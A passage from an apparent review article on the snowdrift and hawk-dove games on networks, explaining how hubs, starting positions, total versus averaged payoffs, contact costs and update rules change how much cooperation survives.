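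Santos and colleagues attribute the difference to links between hubs. On a Barabási-Albert network, the earliest players become the hubs and form a connected group. Cooperators can therefore build a compact cluster among the hubs, even though the network's many long-distance links prevent such clusters elsewhere.

The copying probabilities show why a direct link between hubs matters. Suppose r = 0.5 and a defecting hub with 50 neighbours has only one cooperating neighbour left, so it earns 1.5. If that neighbour is another hub with 50 neighbours, it earns at least 25. When the defecting hub compares itself with this neighbour, it switches to cooperation with probability at least (25 − 1.5)/75, or 0.31.

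If the last cooperating neighbour is an ordinary player with three other cooperating neighbours, it earns 3.5, and the defecting hub copies it with a probability of only 0.03 after picking it. The hub picks this neighbour once in 50 generations on average, whether the neighbour is a hub or an ordinary player. The defecting hub would therefore switch to cooperation after an average of about 160 generations if the neighbour were a hub, and about 1,900 if it were an ordinary player.

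However, more links between hubs do not always help. Brask and Brask rewired networks so that players of similar degree linked to each other as much as possible, while keeping every player's degree fixed. This tended to lower cooperation unless the best-connected half of the players all started as cooperators, probably because hubs in such a network link mostly to other hubs and have few low-degree neighbours to convert. Hubs in a Barabási-Albert network are also connected to each other, but they have many low-degree neighbours as well.

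### Who starts as a cooperator

In most simulations, cooperators start at random positions, so each hub has an even chance of starting as a defector. Brask and Brask tested how much this matters, using networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 10. Half the players always started as cooperators, but the simulations chose them in three ways:

- at random
- at random, with probability proportional to degree
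- by taking the half of the players with the highest degrees

Players accumulated payoffs and followed the replicator rule. Brask and Brask ran each setting 50 times for 10,000 time steps and averaged the cooperator fraction over the last 100 steps. Their snowdrift game is the scaled game with all payoffs multiplied by 1/(2r), which makes no difference under their update rule.

On Barabási-Albert networks, both ways of favouring well-connected players as initial cooperators raised the final level of cooperation at every r tested. The two gave almost the same result, probably because both put cooperators on nearly all the hubs. When the probability of starting as a cooperator is proportional to degree, a player with 50 neighbours is almost certain to start as one. The starting strategies of players with five or six neighbours seem to matter much less.

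On Erdős-Rényi networks, the starting positions had a negligible effect, even when the best-connected half of the players all started as cooperators. These networks have no players with many times the average number of neighbours. At r = 0.5, a cooperator whose neighbours all defect can outscore a rival defector only if it has more than three neighbours for each of the defector's cooperating neighbours, and few players have such an advantage.

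The results for Barabási-Albert networks also qualify those of Santos and colleagues. If favouring hubs raises cooperation at every r, some defectors must survive after a random start, whereas in the 2006 simulations they disappeared. The networks differed in size and average degree. The largest hub typically has about 60 times the average number of neighbours in a network of 10,000 players with an average degree of 4, compared with about 17 times in a network of 1,000 players with an average degree of 10. Smaller networks also have fewer large hubs, so in some runs most of the large hubs start as defectors by chance.

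When Brask and Brask rewired the networks so that players of similar degree linked to each other, the effect of starting positions changed. On scale-free networks, the starting positions then had very little effect on the snowdrift game. On Erdős-Rényi networks, the final level of cooperation at high r rose when exactly the best-connected half of the players started as cooperators, but not when better-connected players were only more likely to start as cooperators.

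Brask and Brask explain this pattern with simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. In the rewired networks, players with similar degrees form clusters joined by only a few links. Defection spreads quickly within a cluster and then stalls at the links to the next one, sometimes for a long time. But if a cluster of cooperators starts with even a few defectors, which Brask and Brask call Trojan horses, defection spreads from inside it. This would explain why a slightly random placement loses the benefit of a perfect one.

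### Larger groups

Many shared tasks involve more than two people. In the group version of the snowdrift game, N drivers meet at a blocked crossroads. Everyone gets home if at least one driver shovels, and those who shovel split the cost c equally. If j drivers shovel, each of them earns b − c/j and the others earn b. If nobody shovels, everyone earns 0.

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2012), in *Collective Evolutionary Dynamics and Spatial Reciprocity under the N-Person Snowdrift Game*, give an equation for the equilibrium in a well-mixed population, which is equivalent to

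Nx(1 − x)^(N−1) = (c/b)[1 − (1 − x)^N].

For N = 2, the fraction of cooperators is the usual 1 − r. Larger groups have fewer cooperators, because it is safer for each player to leave the work to someone else. If doing all the work would cancel half the benefit of getting home, 67 percent of players cooperate in pairs and 26 percent in groups of five.

On a network, each player plays one game with all of its neighbours and one game centred on each neighbour, so a player with k neighbours plays k + 1 games. On a ring network where everyone has four neighbours, Santos, Santos and Pacheco found more cooperation than in a well-mixed population when c/b was low. Above c/b of about 0.3, most populations ended in full defection, although the equation predicts 39 percent cooperators at that point. As in the two-player game on a lattice, the network raises cooperation when c/b is low and lowers it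 when c/b is high.

Marta Santos (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations*, simulated the same group game on Barabási-Albert networks with 1,000 players, an average degree of 4 and accumulated payoffs. Her players followed the Fermi rule. For each possible number of cooperators, she measured how much more likely the next change was to add a cooperator than to remove one, which shows where the stable mixtures are.

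After 150 generations, she found two main stable mixtures for the same payoffs. If the hubs defected, only a small fraction of the population cooperated, mainly some players of intermediate degree and their neighbours. If the hubs cooperated, so did everyone except a few players of low degree. The network can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on what the hubs do. *Dynamics of N-person snowdrift games in structured populations* (2012) also reports several equilibria on heterogeneous networks.

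In this model, whether cooperation initially grew or declined depended on where cooperators were placed. At c/b = 0.9, cooperators placed at random tended to decline at first, whatever their number. When placement mildly favoured well-connected players, cooperation tended to grow if at least about 25 percent of the population cooperated at the start. When the bias was stronger, with the probability of being a cooperator proportional to at least the square root of a player's degree, cooperation tended to grow from any starting level. These measurements describe only the first changes, before the arrangement of strategies on the network has had time to shift.

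Marta Santos used two linked hubs to show how a cooperating hub can win from a bad starting position. Suppose that each hub also has 18 neighbours with no other links, and that b = 1 and c = 0.7. One hub cooperates and all of its 18 neighbours defect. The other hub defects and all of its 18 neighbours cooperate. The most probable sequence is then:

1. The defecting hub earns 20 and the cooperating hub earns 6.7. The defecting hub's neighbours copy it.
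2. The defecting hub now gets home only in the two games that include the cooperating hub, so its payoff falls to 2. The cooperating hub still earns 6.
3. The cooperating hub's neighbours earn 2 each and start to copy it. Once they all cooperate, they share the work with the hub, and its payoff rises to 13.
4. The defecting hub copies the cooperating one, and its neighbours follow.

The mechanism is the same as in the two-player game, where S is positive. A cooperator who does all the work in every game still earns b − c per game, which is also positive. The sequence is not certain, because the cooperating hub could copy the defecting hub while the defecting hub still earns 20. If both hubs defect, their neighbours soon do too, which helps explain the second stable mixture.

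Some group tasks need a minimum number of cooperators. Marta Santos found that when at least two or three players had to shovel, high costs removed the stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors on Barabási-Albert networks. The population then moved towards full cooperation or full defection, depending on how many players cooperated at the start. At some of these costs, a well-mixed population would always end in full defection.

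The advantage of cooperating hubs also depends on how a model turns links into games. In *Cooperation in N-person evolutionary snowdrift game in scale-free Barabási–Albert networks*, Lee, Chan and colleagues (2008) found the opposite pattern in one of their models, where group size varied from player to player. When the cost of cooperating was low, players with few neighbours mostly cooperated and hubs mostly defected. Cooperators also tended not to be neighbours of each other.

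A possible explanation is that a hub in one large group can nearly always rely on somebody else to do the work. If it earns only from that group, it also misses the extra income from playing many games. In a second model, where all groups had the same size, cooperation did not fall steadily as the cost rose. Hubs therefore don't favour cooperation in every group version of the snowdrift game.

Recent studies use hypergraphs, in which a single link can join a whole group of players. A player's hyperdegree is the number of groups it belongs to, so group size and the number of games can vary independently. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the group snowdrift game under weak selection. Its simulations include hypergraphs with unequal hyperdegrees, some of them built from real data. But each player averages its payoffs,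 so belonging to many groups does not in itself bring a higher payoff. The study also measures which strategy is more likely to take over, not the share of cooperators when both strategies persist.

Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, let payoffs accumulate. In their game, each cooperator pays c into a common project, and all ℓ members of the group share the benefit equally. The first cooperator adds b to the benefit, the second adds δb, the third δ²b, and so on. If δ is below 1, each additional cooperator adds less than the one before, and the game becomes a group version of the snowdrift game. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors then coexist if

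ℓ < b/c < ℓ/δ^(ℓ−1).

In groups of three with δ = 0.5, this means b/c must lie between 3 and 12. At b/c = 6, the population settles at 59 percent cooperators. A lone cooperator in a group earns b/ℓ − c, which is positive whenever b/c exceeds ℓ. Throughout the range where the strategies coexist, a cooperator who belongs to many groups therefore has a guaranteed income, as a hub does in the two-player game.

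Llabrés and colleagues found that scale-free hypergraphs, where a few players belong to very many groups, promote cooperation compared with a well-mixed population. The result depends strongly on where the cooperators start and on whether players with similar hyperdegrees tend to share groups.

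## How the counting of payoffs changes the result

The rise in cooperation on scale-free networks depends on adding up each player's payoffs. When players compare average payoffs instead, or lose some payoff for each contact, a hub can earn less than its neighbors, and most or all of the rise disappears.

At r = 0.5, a cooperator with 50 defecting neighbours earns 0.5 per game, and a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 1.5.

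| Way of counting | Cooperator, 50 defecting neighbours | Defector, 4 cooperating neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 25 | 6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total, with a charge of 1 per contact | −25 | 2 |

If these two players are neighbours and follow the replicator rule, the defector may copy the cooperator under the first count, but the cooperator may copy the defector under the other two. A charge of about 0.41 per contact makes the two totals equal.

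With averaged payoffs, having many neighbours does not protect a cooperating hub. The hub averages at most 1, when all its neighbours cooperate, while a defector with only cooperating neighbours averages 1 + r. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) point out in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* that this makes players especially vulnerable to defectors with a single link. A defector whose only neighbour is a cooperating hub gets the highest possible average.

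### Adding a constant to every payoff

Adding the same amount β to all four payoffs leaves each player's best move and the replicator prediction unchanged, because β cancels out of every comparison between the two strategies. On a network with summed payoffs, however, a player with k neighbours gains βk. For the replicator rule that Santos and colleagues used on scale-free networks, Luthi and colleagues show that the constant changes the probability that player i copies a higher-earning neighbour j by

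β(k_j − k_i)/(Dk_max),

where D is the largest payoff difference possible in one game and k_max is the larger of the two degrees. The change is zero when the degrees are equal. It is also zero with averaged payoffs, because every player's average then rises by exactly β.

Luthi and colleagues simulated the hawk-dove game with 4,900 players and an average degree of 4. They started with R = 1 and P = 0, then either added 1 to every payoff or subtracted 1. After the subtraction, scale-free networks had less cooperation than the square lattice. After the addition, they had no more cooperation than random networks, and runs with identical payoffs ended at very different levels of cooperation.

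The totals of a hub with 50 neighbours at r = 0.5 suggest why:

| Constant added | Cooperating hub, all neighbours defect | Cooperating hub, all neighbours cooperate | Defecting hub, all neighbours defect | Most a player with 4 neighbours can earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 75 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 25 | −25 | 4 |
| −1 | −25 | 0 | −50 | 2 |

If each player gets an extra 1 per game, a defecting hub still earns 50 after its neighbours have copied it, far more than any ordinary player, so it keeps defecting. Each hub then tends to keep its starting strategy, and the outcome depends on which hubs happened to start as cooperators and which as defectors. If each player gets 1 less per game, a cooperating hub earns nothing even when all its neighbours cooperate, so players with few links can easily earn more.

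Luthi and colleagues propose subtracting from each payoff the amount that a player can guarantee itself in a single game. In the snowdrift game this is S, since a cooperator never earns less. Adding a constant to all payoffs raises the guaranteed amount equally, so the constant cancels. The scaled game's payoffs become r for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 2r for defecting against a cooperator and −(1 − r) for mutual defection. At r = 0.5, these payoffs correspond to the −0.5 row in the table.

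With this count, a cooperating hub earns nothing from defecting neighbours, but a defecting hub still does badly once its neighbours have copied it. In simulations, cooperation on scale-free networks remained well above the standard theory's prediction over large ranges of payoffs, though the increase was generally smaller than with plain totals.

The corrected payoffs are those of the original hawk-dove game. Adding a constant to them gives the snowdrift game. The constant doesn't change the result in a well-mixed population, but on a network where payoffs are summed, it guarantees cooperating hubs a payoff from every neighbor. For example, a dove that retreats from 50 hawks gains nothing, while a driver who clears 50 roads alone gains 50(b − c). The two games have the same replicator prediction, but a scale-free network can shift the level of cooperation differently in each.

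Subtracting S makes the result independent of an arbitrary constant, but only by choosing one constant for every situation. Whether meeting a defector is better for a cooperator than meeting nobody depends on the animals or people involved, and in the snowdrift story it is better.

### A cost for each contact

Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, treated the constant as a cost h that players pay for each neighbour in every generation. He compared Barabási-Albert networks with random networks of equal degree, each with 5,000 players and an average degree of 8. Half the players started as cooperators. Every player summed their payoffs and followed the replicator rule for 5,000 generations.

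On the equal-degree networks, the contact cost had no effect, and the fraction of cooperators stayed close to 1 − r. On the scale-free networks, Masuda found three ranges:

| Contact cost h | Result in the snowdrift game on scale-free networks |
|---|---|
| Near zero or negative | More cooperators than on equal-degree networks |
| About 1 | No advantage over equal-degree networks |
| 2 or more | The fraction of cooperators hardly depends on r after 5,000 generations |

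Masuda's payoffs equal those of the scaled game at r = 0.5. If each link has a cost h, a cooperator earns at least 0.5 − h from each neighbour. Without this cost, a cooperating hub needs 13 neighbours to be sure of earning more than any defector with four neighbours. With a cost of 0.4 it needs 45, and with a cost of 0.5 or more no number of neighbours is enough.

In the middle range, having many neighbours becomes a disadvantage. Masuda measured this in a borderline prisoner's dilemma with S = P = 0 and T = 1.5. When the contact cost h was below 0.24, total payoffs rose with the number of neighbours and hubs seldom changed strategy. Above 0.24, total payoffs fell with the number of neighbours, and hubs changed strategy more often than other players. The contact cost reduced cooperation less in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

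When h is 2 or more, players with few neighbours lose the least, so they rarely copy anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, some kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. The fraction of cooperators after 5,000 generations therefore mostly reflects the even split at the start rather than a long-run equilibrium, and any apparent advantage of scale-free networks in this range is weak evidence about the effect of the shift.

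The boundaries between the ranges are rough, partly because the same h reduces payoffs more at higher r. In the units of the scaled game, Masuda's contact cost is 2rh. With h = 1, the cost is only 0.2 at r = 0.1, where a cooperator earns at least 0.9 per game before the deduction. At r = 0.9, the cost is 1.8 and a cooperator's minimum payoff before the deduction is 0.1. Contact costs are therefore most damaging at high r, where hubs could otherwise raise cooperation the most.

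Masuda also varied S and T separately and found that, over a wide range of payoffs, a contact cost of 0.5 removed the advantage of scale-free networks. The correction used by Luthi and colleagues also works like a contact cost, but it left part of the advantage intact. Their cost always equals S, so a cooperator never loses by meeting a defector. Masuda's fixed cost of 0.5 exceeds S in half of the snowdrift games considered, and in those games every defecting neighbour lowers a cooperating hub's total. The average degree also differed: it was 8 in Masuda's networks and 4 in those of Luthi and colleagues.

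### Averaged payoffs on scale-free networks

Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, repeated Santos and Pacheco's simulations of the snowdrift game using both total and average payoffs. They used Barabási-Albert networks of 10,000 players with an average degree of 4, and the replicator rule. They reproduced the high levels of cooperation at every r when they used totals, but cooperation fell to about the level found on regular and random networks when they used averages.

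They also tried payoffs between the total and the average, dividing each player's total by k^d, where k is the player's number of neighbors and d ranges from 0 (the total) to 1 (the average). In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell steadily as d rose. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, found the same steady decline, down to the level of regular networks. Cooperators still occupied the hubs when partial division had already reduced overall cooperation to a moderate level. This suggests that hubs lose their influence over other players before they lose their own tendency to cooperate.

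Averaging payoffs also keeps defecting hubs from disrupting cooperation. Once cooperation had become established, Tomassini and colleagues turned between one and five cooperating hubs into defectors. When payoffs were totalled, about a third of the snowdrift runs had not recovered after another 6,000 time steps, but the change had no noticeable effect when payoffs were averaged.

Averaging payoffs can make hubs a disadvantage for cooperators. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* compares Barabási-Albert networks of 2,500 players with square lattices of the same size and average degree, under the Fermi rule. With total payoffs, the scale-free networks had more cooperation than the lattices in all the social dilemmas. Averaging made this benefit much weaker, and the scale-free networks had less cooperation than the lattices when T was below 1 + S (r below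 0.5 in the scaled game).

In the weak-selection theory of pairwise comparison, r = 0.5 is also the point where the shift on an equal-degree network changes from upward to downward. One possible explanation is therefore that hubs with averaged payoffs weaken both the upward and downward effects of the lattice, bringing the mix of cooperators and defectors closer to the replicator prediction.

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* gives the exact condition under which a population on a large star network, with weak selection and rare copying errors, spends more time all-cooperating than all-defecting. The condition is T − S < 2 when payoffs are totalled and T − S < 1/2 when they are averaged. Since T − S = 2r in the scaled game, cooperation has the advantage at every r with totals, but only below r = 0.25 with averages. In a large well-mixed population the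 limit is r = 0.5. These conditions do not give the share of cooperators when both strategies persist.

Switching from totals to averages also weakens selection under some update rules. If everyone has k neighbours, totals are k times as large as averages, so using totals under the Fermi rule has the same effect as multiplying β by k. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) notes that averaging can shrink fitness differences even when β stays the same. The replicator rule avoids this problem on equal-degree networks because it divides total payoff differences by the degree, so Tomassini and colleagues' comparison is cleaner evidence that the loss of cooperation comes from the hubs.

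### Rings with randomly rewired links

Unequal degrees still affect the snowdrift game when players average their payoffs. In *Networking Effects on Cooperation in Evolutionary Snowdrift Game*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2006) placed 1,000 players in a ring and linked each one to its K nearest neighbours on either side. They then moved one end of each link to a random player with probability q. The average degree stays at 2K, but degrees become more unequal as q rises. Players averaged their payoffs and followed the replicator rule for 10,000 time steps.

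On the original rings, defectors died out when r was very low and cooperators died out when r was high. Over a wide range in between, the fraction of players who cooperated was below 1 − r. Lattices show the same pattern.

The threshold for defectors follows from a comparison of averages. A lone defector among cooperators averages 1 + r, more than any cooperator, so it never switches. After a neighbour copies it, each of the two defectors has one neighbour who gives it nothing, and averages (1 + r)(1 − 1/(2K)). A cooperator next to only one of them averages 1 − r/(2K). The cooperator earns more if

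r < 1/(2K).

Below this threshold of 1/(2K), cooperators can replace both defectors at once, and defection disappears. The simulations agreed with this threshold for K = 1 and K = 2, but for K of 3 or more, the observed threshold was closer to 1/(2K + 1). Between these two values, a cooperator next to both defectors earns less than they do and may copy them, so the pair of defectors usually grows before it can vanish. When Zhong and colleagues extended the runs to 300,000 steps, the observed threshold moved only slowly towards 1/(2K).

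Rewiring brought cooperation closer to the replicator prediction over much of the range. Defectors survived at lower values of r than on the ring, and cooperators survived at higher ones. Zhong and colleagues fitted the threshold for defectors, r_D, with the formula

1/r_D(q) = 1/r_D(0) + aσ, where σ = √(K(2q − q²))

is the standard deviation of the degrees. With only one fitted constant a for each K, the formula matched the simulations closely. For K = 3, a is 2.15. If the threshold on the original ring is 1/7, or 0.14, the formula puts it at 0.09 when q = 1. Zhong and colleagues also found that the threshold for cooperators is roughly 1 − 2r_D, which would then rise from 0.71 to 0.81.

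A well-connected defector is harder to eliminate because one defecting neighbour hardly lowers its average payoff. If all its other neighbours cooperate, it averages 83 percent of 1 + r with six neighbours and 92 percent with twelve. In a well-mixed population, neither strategy dies out at any r between 0 and 1, and the rewired networks come closer to this. Zhong and colleagues note that rewiring has a similar effect to giving everyone more neighbours. Unequal degrees therefore seem to reduce the shift when payoffs are averaged, but they turn it into an increase in cooperation when payoffs are totalled.

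The fit is good evidence that the thresholds vary with the spread of degrees, but rewiring also breaks up triangles. Zhong and colleagues argue that clustering is not the cause. On the original rings, r_D falls as K and clustering rise, so they expect r_D to rise if rewiring reduces clustering, but it falls. However, a larger K also means more neighbours, which lowers r_D by itself. Triangles lower cooperation on lattices, so losing them may explain some of the recovery after rewiring.

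### Costs that depend on a player's connections

*Asymmetric cost in snowdrift game on scale-free networks* (2009) divides the work between two cooperators according to how many neighbours each has, instead of equally. When the split favoured well-connected cooperators, cooperation rose strongly and hubs became richer at the expense of their neighbours. When it favoured poorly connected cooperators, cooperation fell sharply and wealth was more evenly distributed.

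At r = 0.5, a cooperating hub that leaves all the work to its cooperating neighbours earns 1.5 from each of them and 0.5 from each defecting neighbour. Each defecting neighbour who copies the hub therefore adds 1 to its total, twice as much as with an equal split. If the hub always does all the work, it earns 0.5 from every neighbour. Its total then stays the same when neighbours copy it, which removes the feedback that favours cooperating hubs.

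How a cooperator's total cost depends on its degree can have a similar effect. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* simulated the prisoner's dilemma with cooperators that either paid the full cost in every game or divided one fixed cost evenly among their neighbours. On scale-free networks, cooperators already dominated when they paid in every game, and the fixed cost greatly increased their advantage.

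### When to add and when to average

Researchers still use both total and average payoffs. Wang and colleagues divide each player's payoff by that player's weighted degree in their 2025 study of social networks. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) also averages payoffs by default, to keep them on a consistent scale, but describes totals as more intuitive for real systems.

Adding payoffs suits situations in which each link brings a separate game and the gains accumulate, such as food from several partners. Luthi and colleagues argue that people with many contacts have managed to establish and maintain them, perhaps through social skill or opportunity, and that a model should let them benefit. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* also argues for adding, because averaging effectively makes players play different games. If a hub has 50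 neighbours, averaging divides its payoff from each game by 50, while a neighbour with only one link keeps its whole payoff. When payoffs are added, everyone plays the same game, though at different rates.

The case for averaging payoffs is that time is limited and contacts take resources to maintain. *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations* (2016) makes the second argument. It found qualitatively similar results with both ways of counting, but it mainly tested what happens when players face a mixture of different games, so it does not contradict the large effect of the counting method on scale-free networks.

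Tomassini and colleagues also object to the networks usually used. In the Barabási-Albert model, forming a link takes no effort or resources, which may suit citations but not most social ties. When players on such a network add up their payoffs, hubs benefit from having many links that took no effort or resources to form.

These arguments support some limit on a hub's total payoff, but not necessarily dividing it by degree. Subtracting a cost for each contact can leave a hub with less than a player who has no contacts. Averaging never does this when payoffs are positive. Masuda's model therefore describes costly contacts more directly than averaging does.

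Even when players have limited time, hubs can play more games than others, so averaging payoffs is not always appropriate. Suppose each player has time to start only one game, with a random neighbour, but accepts every invitation. If the degrees of neighbours are unrelated, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* shows that a player with k neighbours plays about 1 + k/m games, where m is the average degree. With m = 4, a hub with 50 neighbours plays 13.5 games and a player with four neighbours plays two. In the example at r = 0.5, the cooperating hub then still earns more than the defector, 6.75 compared with 3. Averaging is appropriate if hubs turn down enough invitations that everyone plays equally often.

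The result also depends on how long players add up their payoffs. In another model from the same study, players accumulate payoffs until they copy someone, then start again from zero. If many games take place between updates, players on a lattice who happen to play more games earn more, copy less and so accumulate still more. They act like hubs even though everyone has the same number of neighbours, and lattices then support nearly as much cooperation as scale-free networks. When games are rare compared with updates, scale-free networks support more cooperation than lattices.

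A player's effect on others may also depend on what it provides. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, distinguish three common cases in which a player pays to help its neighbours:

| Cost to the giver | Benefit to each neighbour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the number of neighbours | Fixed | Giving each person in need as much blood as possible |
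| Fixed | Shrinks as the number of neighbours grows | Dividing a fixed blood donation among those in need |
| Fixed | Fixed | Maintaining a park or writing open-source software |

When all players have the same number of neighbours, these cases differ only in the scale of costs and benefits. When the numbers differ, the cases lead to different outcomes. The first corresponds to adding up payoffs from separate games. The second resembles averaging, but it divides a benefit by the giver's number of neighbours, while averaging divides a player's total payoff by that player's own number of neighbours.

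The third case is closest to a hub that clears one road for all its neighbours. The hub bears the cost once, however many people benefit, so a model that counts the cost for every link overstates the hub's total. McAvoy and colleagues study only helpers whose cost is the same whether or not others help, so their results do not apply directly to the snowdrift game, where cooperators share the work.

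## How the update rule changes the result

In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli reported that a lattice often raises the share of doves in the hawk-dove game above the replicator prediction. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli found that lattices lower cooperation at most values of r. Both studies used the same game but different update rules. Killingback and Doebeli's players copied their best neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli's followed a version of the replicator rule.

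Roca and colleagues ran both rules on the eight-neighbour lattice and found that this difference explains the contradiction. The lattice begins to lower cooperation at T ≈ 1.15 (r ≈ 0.15) under the replicator rule, but only at T ≈ 1.7 (r ≈ 0.7) when players copy their best neighbour. Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini (2006) point out in *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks* that the supplementary material of Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 paper also shows the lattice raising cooperation when players copy the best.

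### Copying the best neighbour

When players copy their best neighbour, chance only decides ties once the game has started. At r = 0.7, a cooperator on the straight edge of a large group earns 5.9 and the defector facing it earns 5.1. So if all players revise at once, every defector along the edge switches to cooperating, and the edge advances one row and stays straight. Under the replicator rule, defectors switch at different moments, so the edge becomes ragged and the group breaks up.

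Cooperators on the edge are also safer when players copy their highest-earning neighbour. Each has a neighbour further inside the group who meets only cooperators and earns 8, more than any defector outside. A straight edge advances as long as its cooperators earn more than the defectors next to them, which requires 5 + 3(1 − r) > 3(1 + r), or r < 5/6.

Defectors still survive, because a lone defector among cooperators earns more than any of them. At r = 0.3 it earns 10.4, and all eight neighbours copy it. In the resulting three-by-three block, the corner defectors earn 6.5 and the others less, while the cooperators touching the block earn at least 7.1. All the defectors switch back except the one in the middle, which has no cooperating neighbour to copy, and the cycle starts again. When r is above 0.6, a defector at the corner of a block earns 5(1 + r), which is more than 8, the most a cooperator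 can earn, so the block can grow. This helps explain why the lattice no longer raises cooperation at high r.

Payoffs on a lattice take only a few values, so a small change in r can reverse the same payoff comparison across the whole lattice at once. Tomassini and colleagues saw the fraction of doves jump at certain values of r. At r = 0.7, the fraction also fell sharply at the start of each run, then recovered and fluctuated less and less.

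Triangles deepen the fall in cooperation under the replicator rule, but when players copy the best, Roca and colleagues found large increases in cooperation on precisely the lattices that contain triangles. The effect of random regular graphs on the snowdrift game fades with more neighbours under the replicator rule but grows when players copy the best. The effect of hubs depends less on the update rule, since greater degree heterogeneity raised cooperation under both.

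### Three rules on small-world networks

Tomassini and colleagues compared three update rules on the same set of networks. They placed 2,500 players on an eight-neighbour lattice and gave each link a probability of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 1 of being replaced by a link between two random players. The smaller probabilities give small-world networks, and a probability of 1 gives a random network. Players averaged their payoffs, and half of them started as doves.

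| Rule | Effect of the lattice and small-world networks |
|---|---|
| Replicator rule | Fewer doves than the replicator equation predicts over most of the range, and none from r ≈ 0.8 |
| Imitation, in proportion to payoff | More doves than on the random network at low r, fewer at high r |
| Copying the best neighbour, all at once | More doves, with jumps at certain values of r |

Under each rule, the small-world networks gave results closer to those of the lattice than to those of the random network. Under the replicator rule, the random network also had fewer doves than predicted, but some survived above r = 0.8. Two neighbouring doves on a random network rarely share a neighbour, so usually no hawk profits from both, and such a pair can last up to r = 7/8.

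Under the weak-selection formula, imitation raises the fraction of doves above the replicator prediction at every r. In the lattice simulations, the fraction fell below that prediction at high r. The two results are compatible because the formula assumes that the network has no triangles and that payoffs have little effect on which strategy a player copies, and the simulations met neither condition. The formula is therefore a poor guide to clustered networks under stronger selection.

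### The strength of selection

In the Fermi rule, the parameter β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying, and it can be varied without changing anything else. Roca and colleagues ran the rule with β set to 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on the eight-neighbour lattice and on Barabási-Albert networks with an average degree of 8. At β = 10, the results resembled those of the replicator rule, as the lattice reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game and the Barabási-Albert networks increased it. Both effects shrank as β fell.

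Two earlier examples show how fast payoffs lose their influence. The first column of probabilities is for a defector facing the straight edge at r = 0.7, who earns 5.1 and compares itself with a cooperator earning 5.9. The second column is for a defector who earns 6 and compares itself with a cooperating hub earning 25.

| β | Defector copies the cooperator on the edge | Defector copies the hub |
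|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

At β = 0.1, the choice at the edge of the group is almost random, but the defector still usually copies the hub. When payoffs accumulate, hubs should therefore keep their influence at selection strengths where a lattice has lost most of its influence. The formula for pairwise comparison gives a small shift even under very weak selection.

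### Best replies

Players who know the payoffs of the game and can see their neighbours' moves don't need to copy anyone. They can work out which strategy would earn more against those moves. If n of a player's k neighbours cooperate, the player earns

- n + (k − n)(1 − r) by cooperating
- n(1 + r) by defecting.

If n of a player's k neighbours cooperate, the player earns k(1 − r) − n more by cooperating than by defecting. It therefore cooperates when fewer than k(1 − r) of its neighbours do, that is, when the fraction of cooperators around it is below the replicator prediction, 1 − r.

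A player choosing a best reply compares the totals it would earn by cooperating and by defecting against the same neighbours. Its choice is the same whether players add or average their payoffs, and whether or not each contact has a fixed cost. A hub's high total doesn't affect its neighbours' choices either, because they no longer copy it. Best replies therefore remove the mechanism that raises cooperation on scale-free networks when players imitate each other and payoffs accumulate.

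In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (2005), Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues simulated a 100 × 100 lattice of players with four or eight neighbours each. In each round, players who would earn more with the other strategy switched to it with probability p. The value of p affected only how fast the population settled. The researchers call the players myopic because each player assumes that its neighbours will not change strategy.

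The fraction of cooperators fell in steps as r rose. A player always has a whole number of cooperating neighbours, so the outcome changes only when r passes a multiple of 1/k, where k is the number of neighbours. With eight neighbours, for example, the threshold is 6.96 at r = 0.13 and 6.08 at r = 0.24, so in both cases players cooperate if six or fewer of their neighbours do.

| Cost ratio r | Replicator prediction | Best replies, eight-neighbour lattice |
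|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Above 0.875 | Between 0.75 and 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | About 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | About 0.3 |
| Above 0.875 | Below 0.125 | Between 0.11 and 0.25 |

Best replies on the lattice shift cooperation in the opposite direction from the replicator rule. They lower it when the work takes little effort and raise it when the work takes a lot. Cooperators also survive at every r below 1, because a player whose neighbours all defect earns more by cooperating. Under imitation, that player would have no cooperator to copy.

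The ranges in the table follow from the threshold. When r is below 1/8, a player defects only if all eight neighbours cooperate. Defectors can therefore never be neighbours, and every cooperator must have at least one defecting neighbour. The share of cooperators ranges from 75 percent, when every two-by-two square contains one defector, to 89 percent, when each defector is in the middle of its own three-by-three square.

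Sysi-Aho and colleagues also derived limits that apply whatever the number of neighbours, as long as everyone has the same number. At equilibrium, the fraction of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours is at most 1 − r, and among a defector's neighbours it is at least 1 − r. Putting these values into the identity x q(C|C) + (1 − x) q(C|D) = x from pair approximation gives

(1 − r)/(2 − r) ≤ x ≤ 1/(1 + r).

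The limits are wide. At r = 0.2, they allow anything from 44 to 83 percent cooperators.

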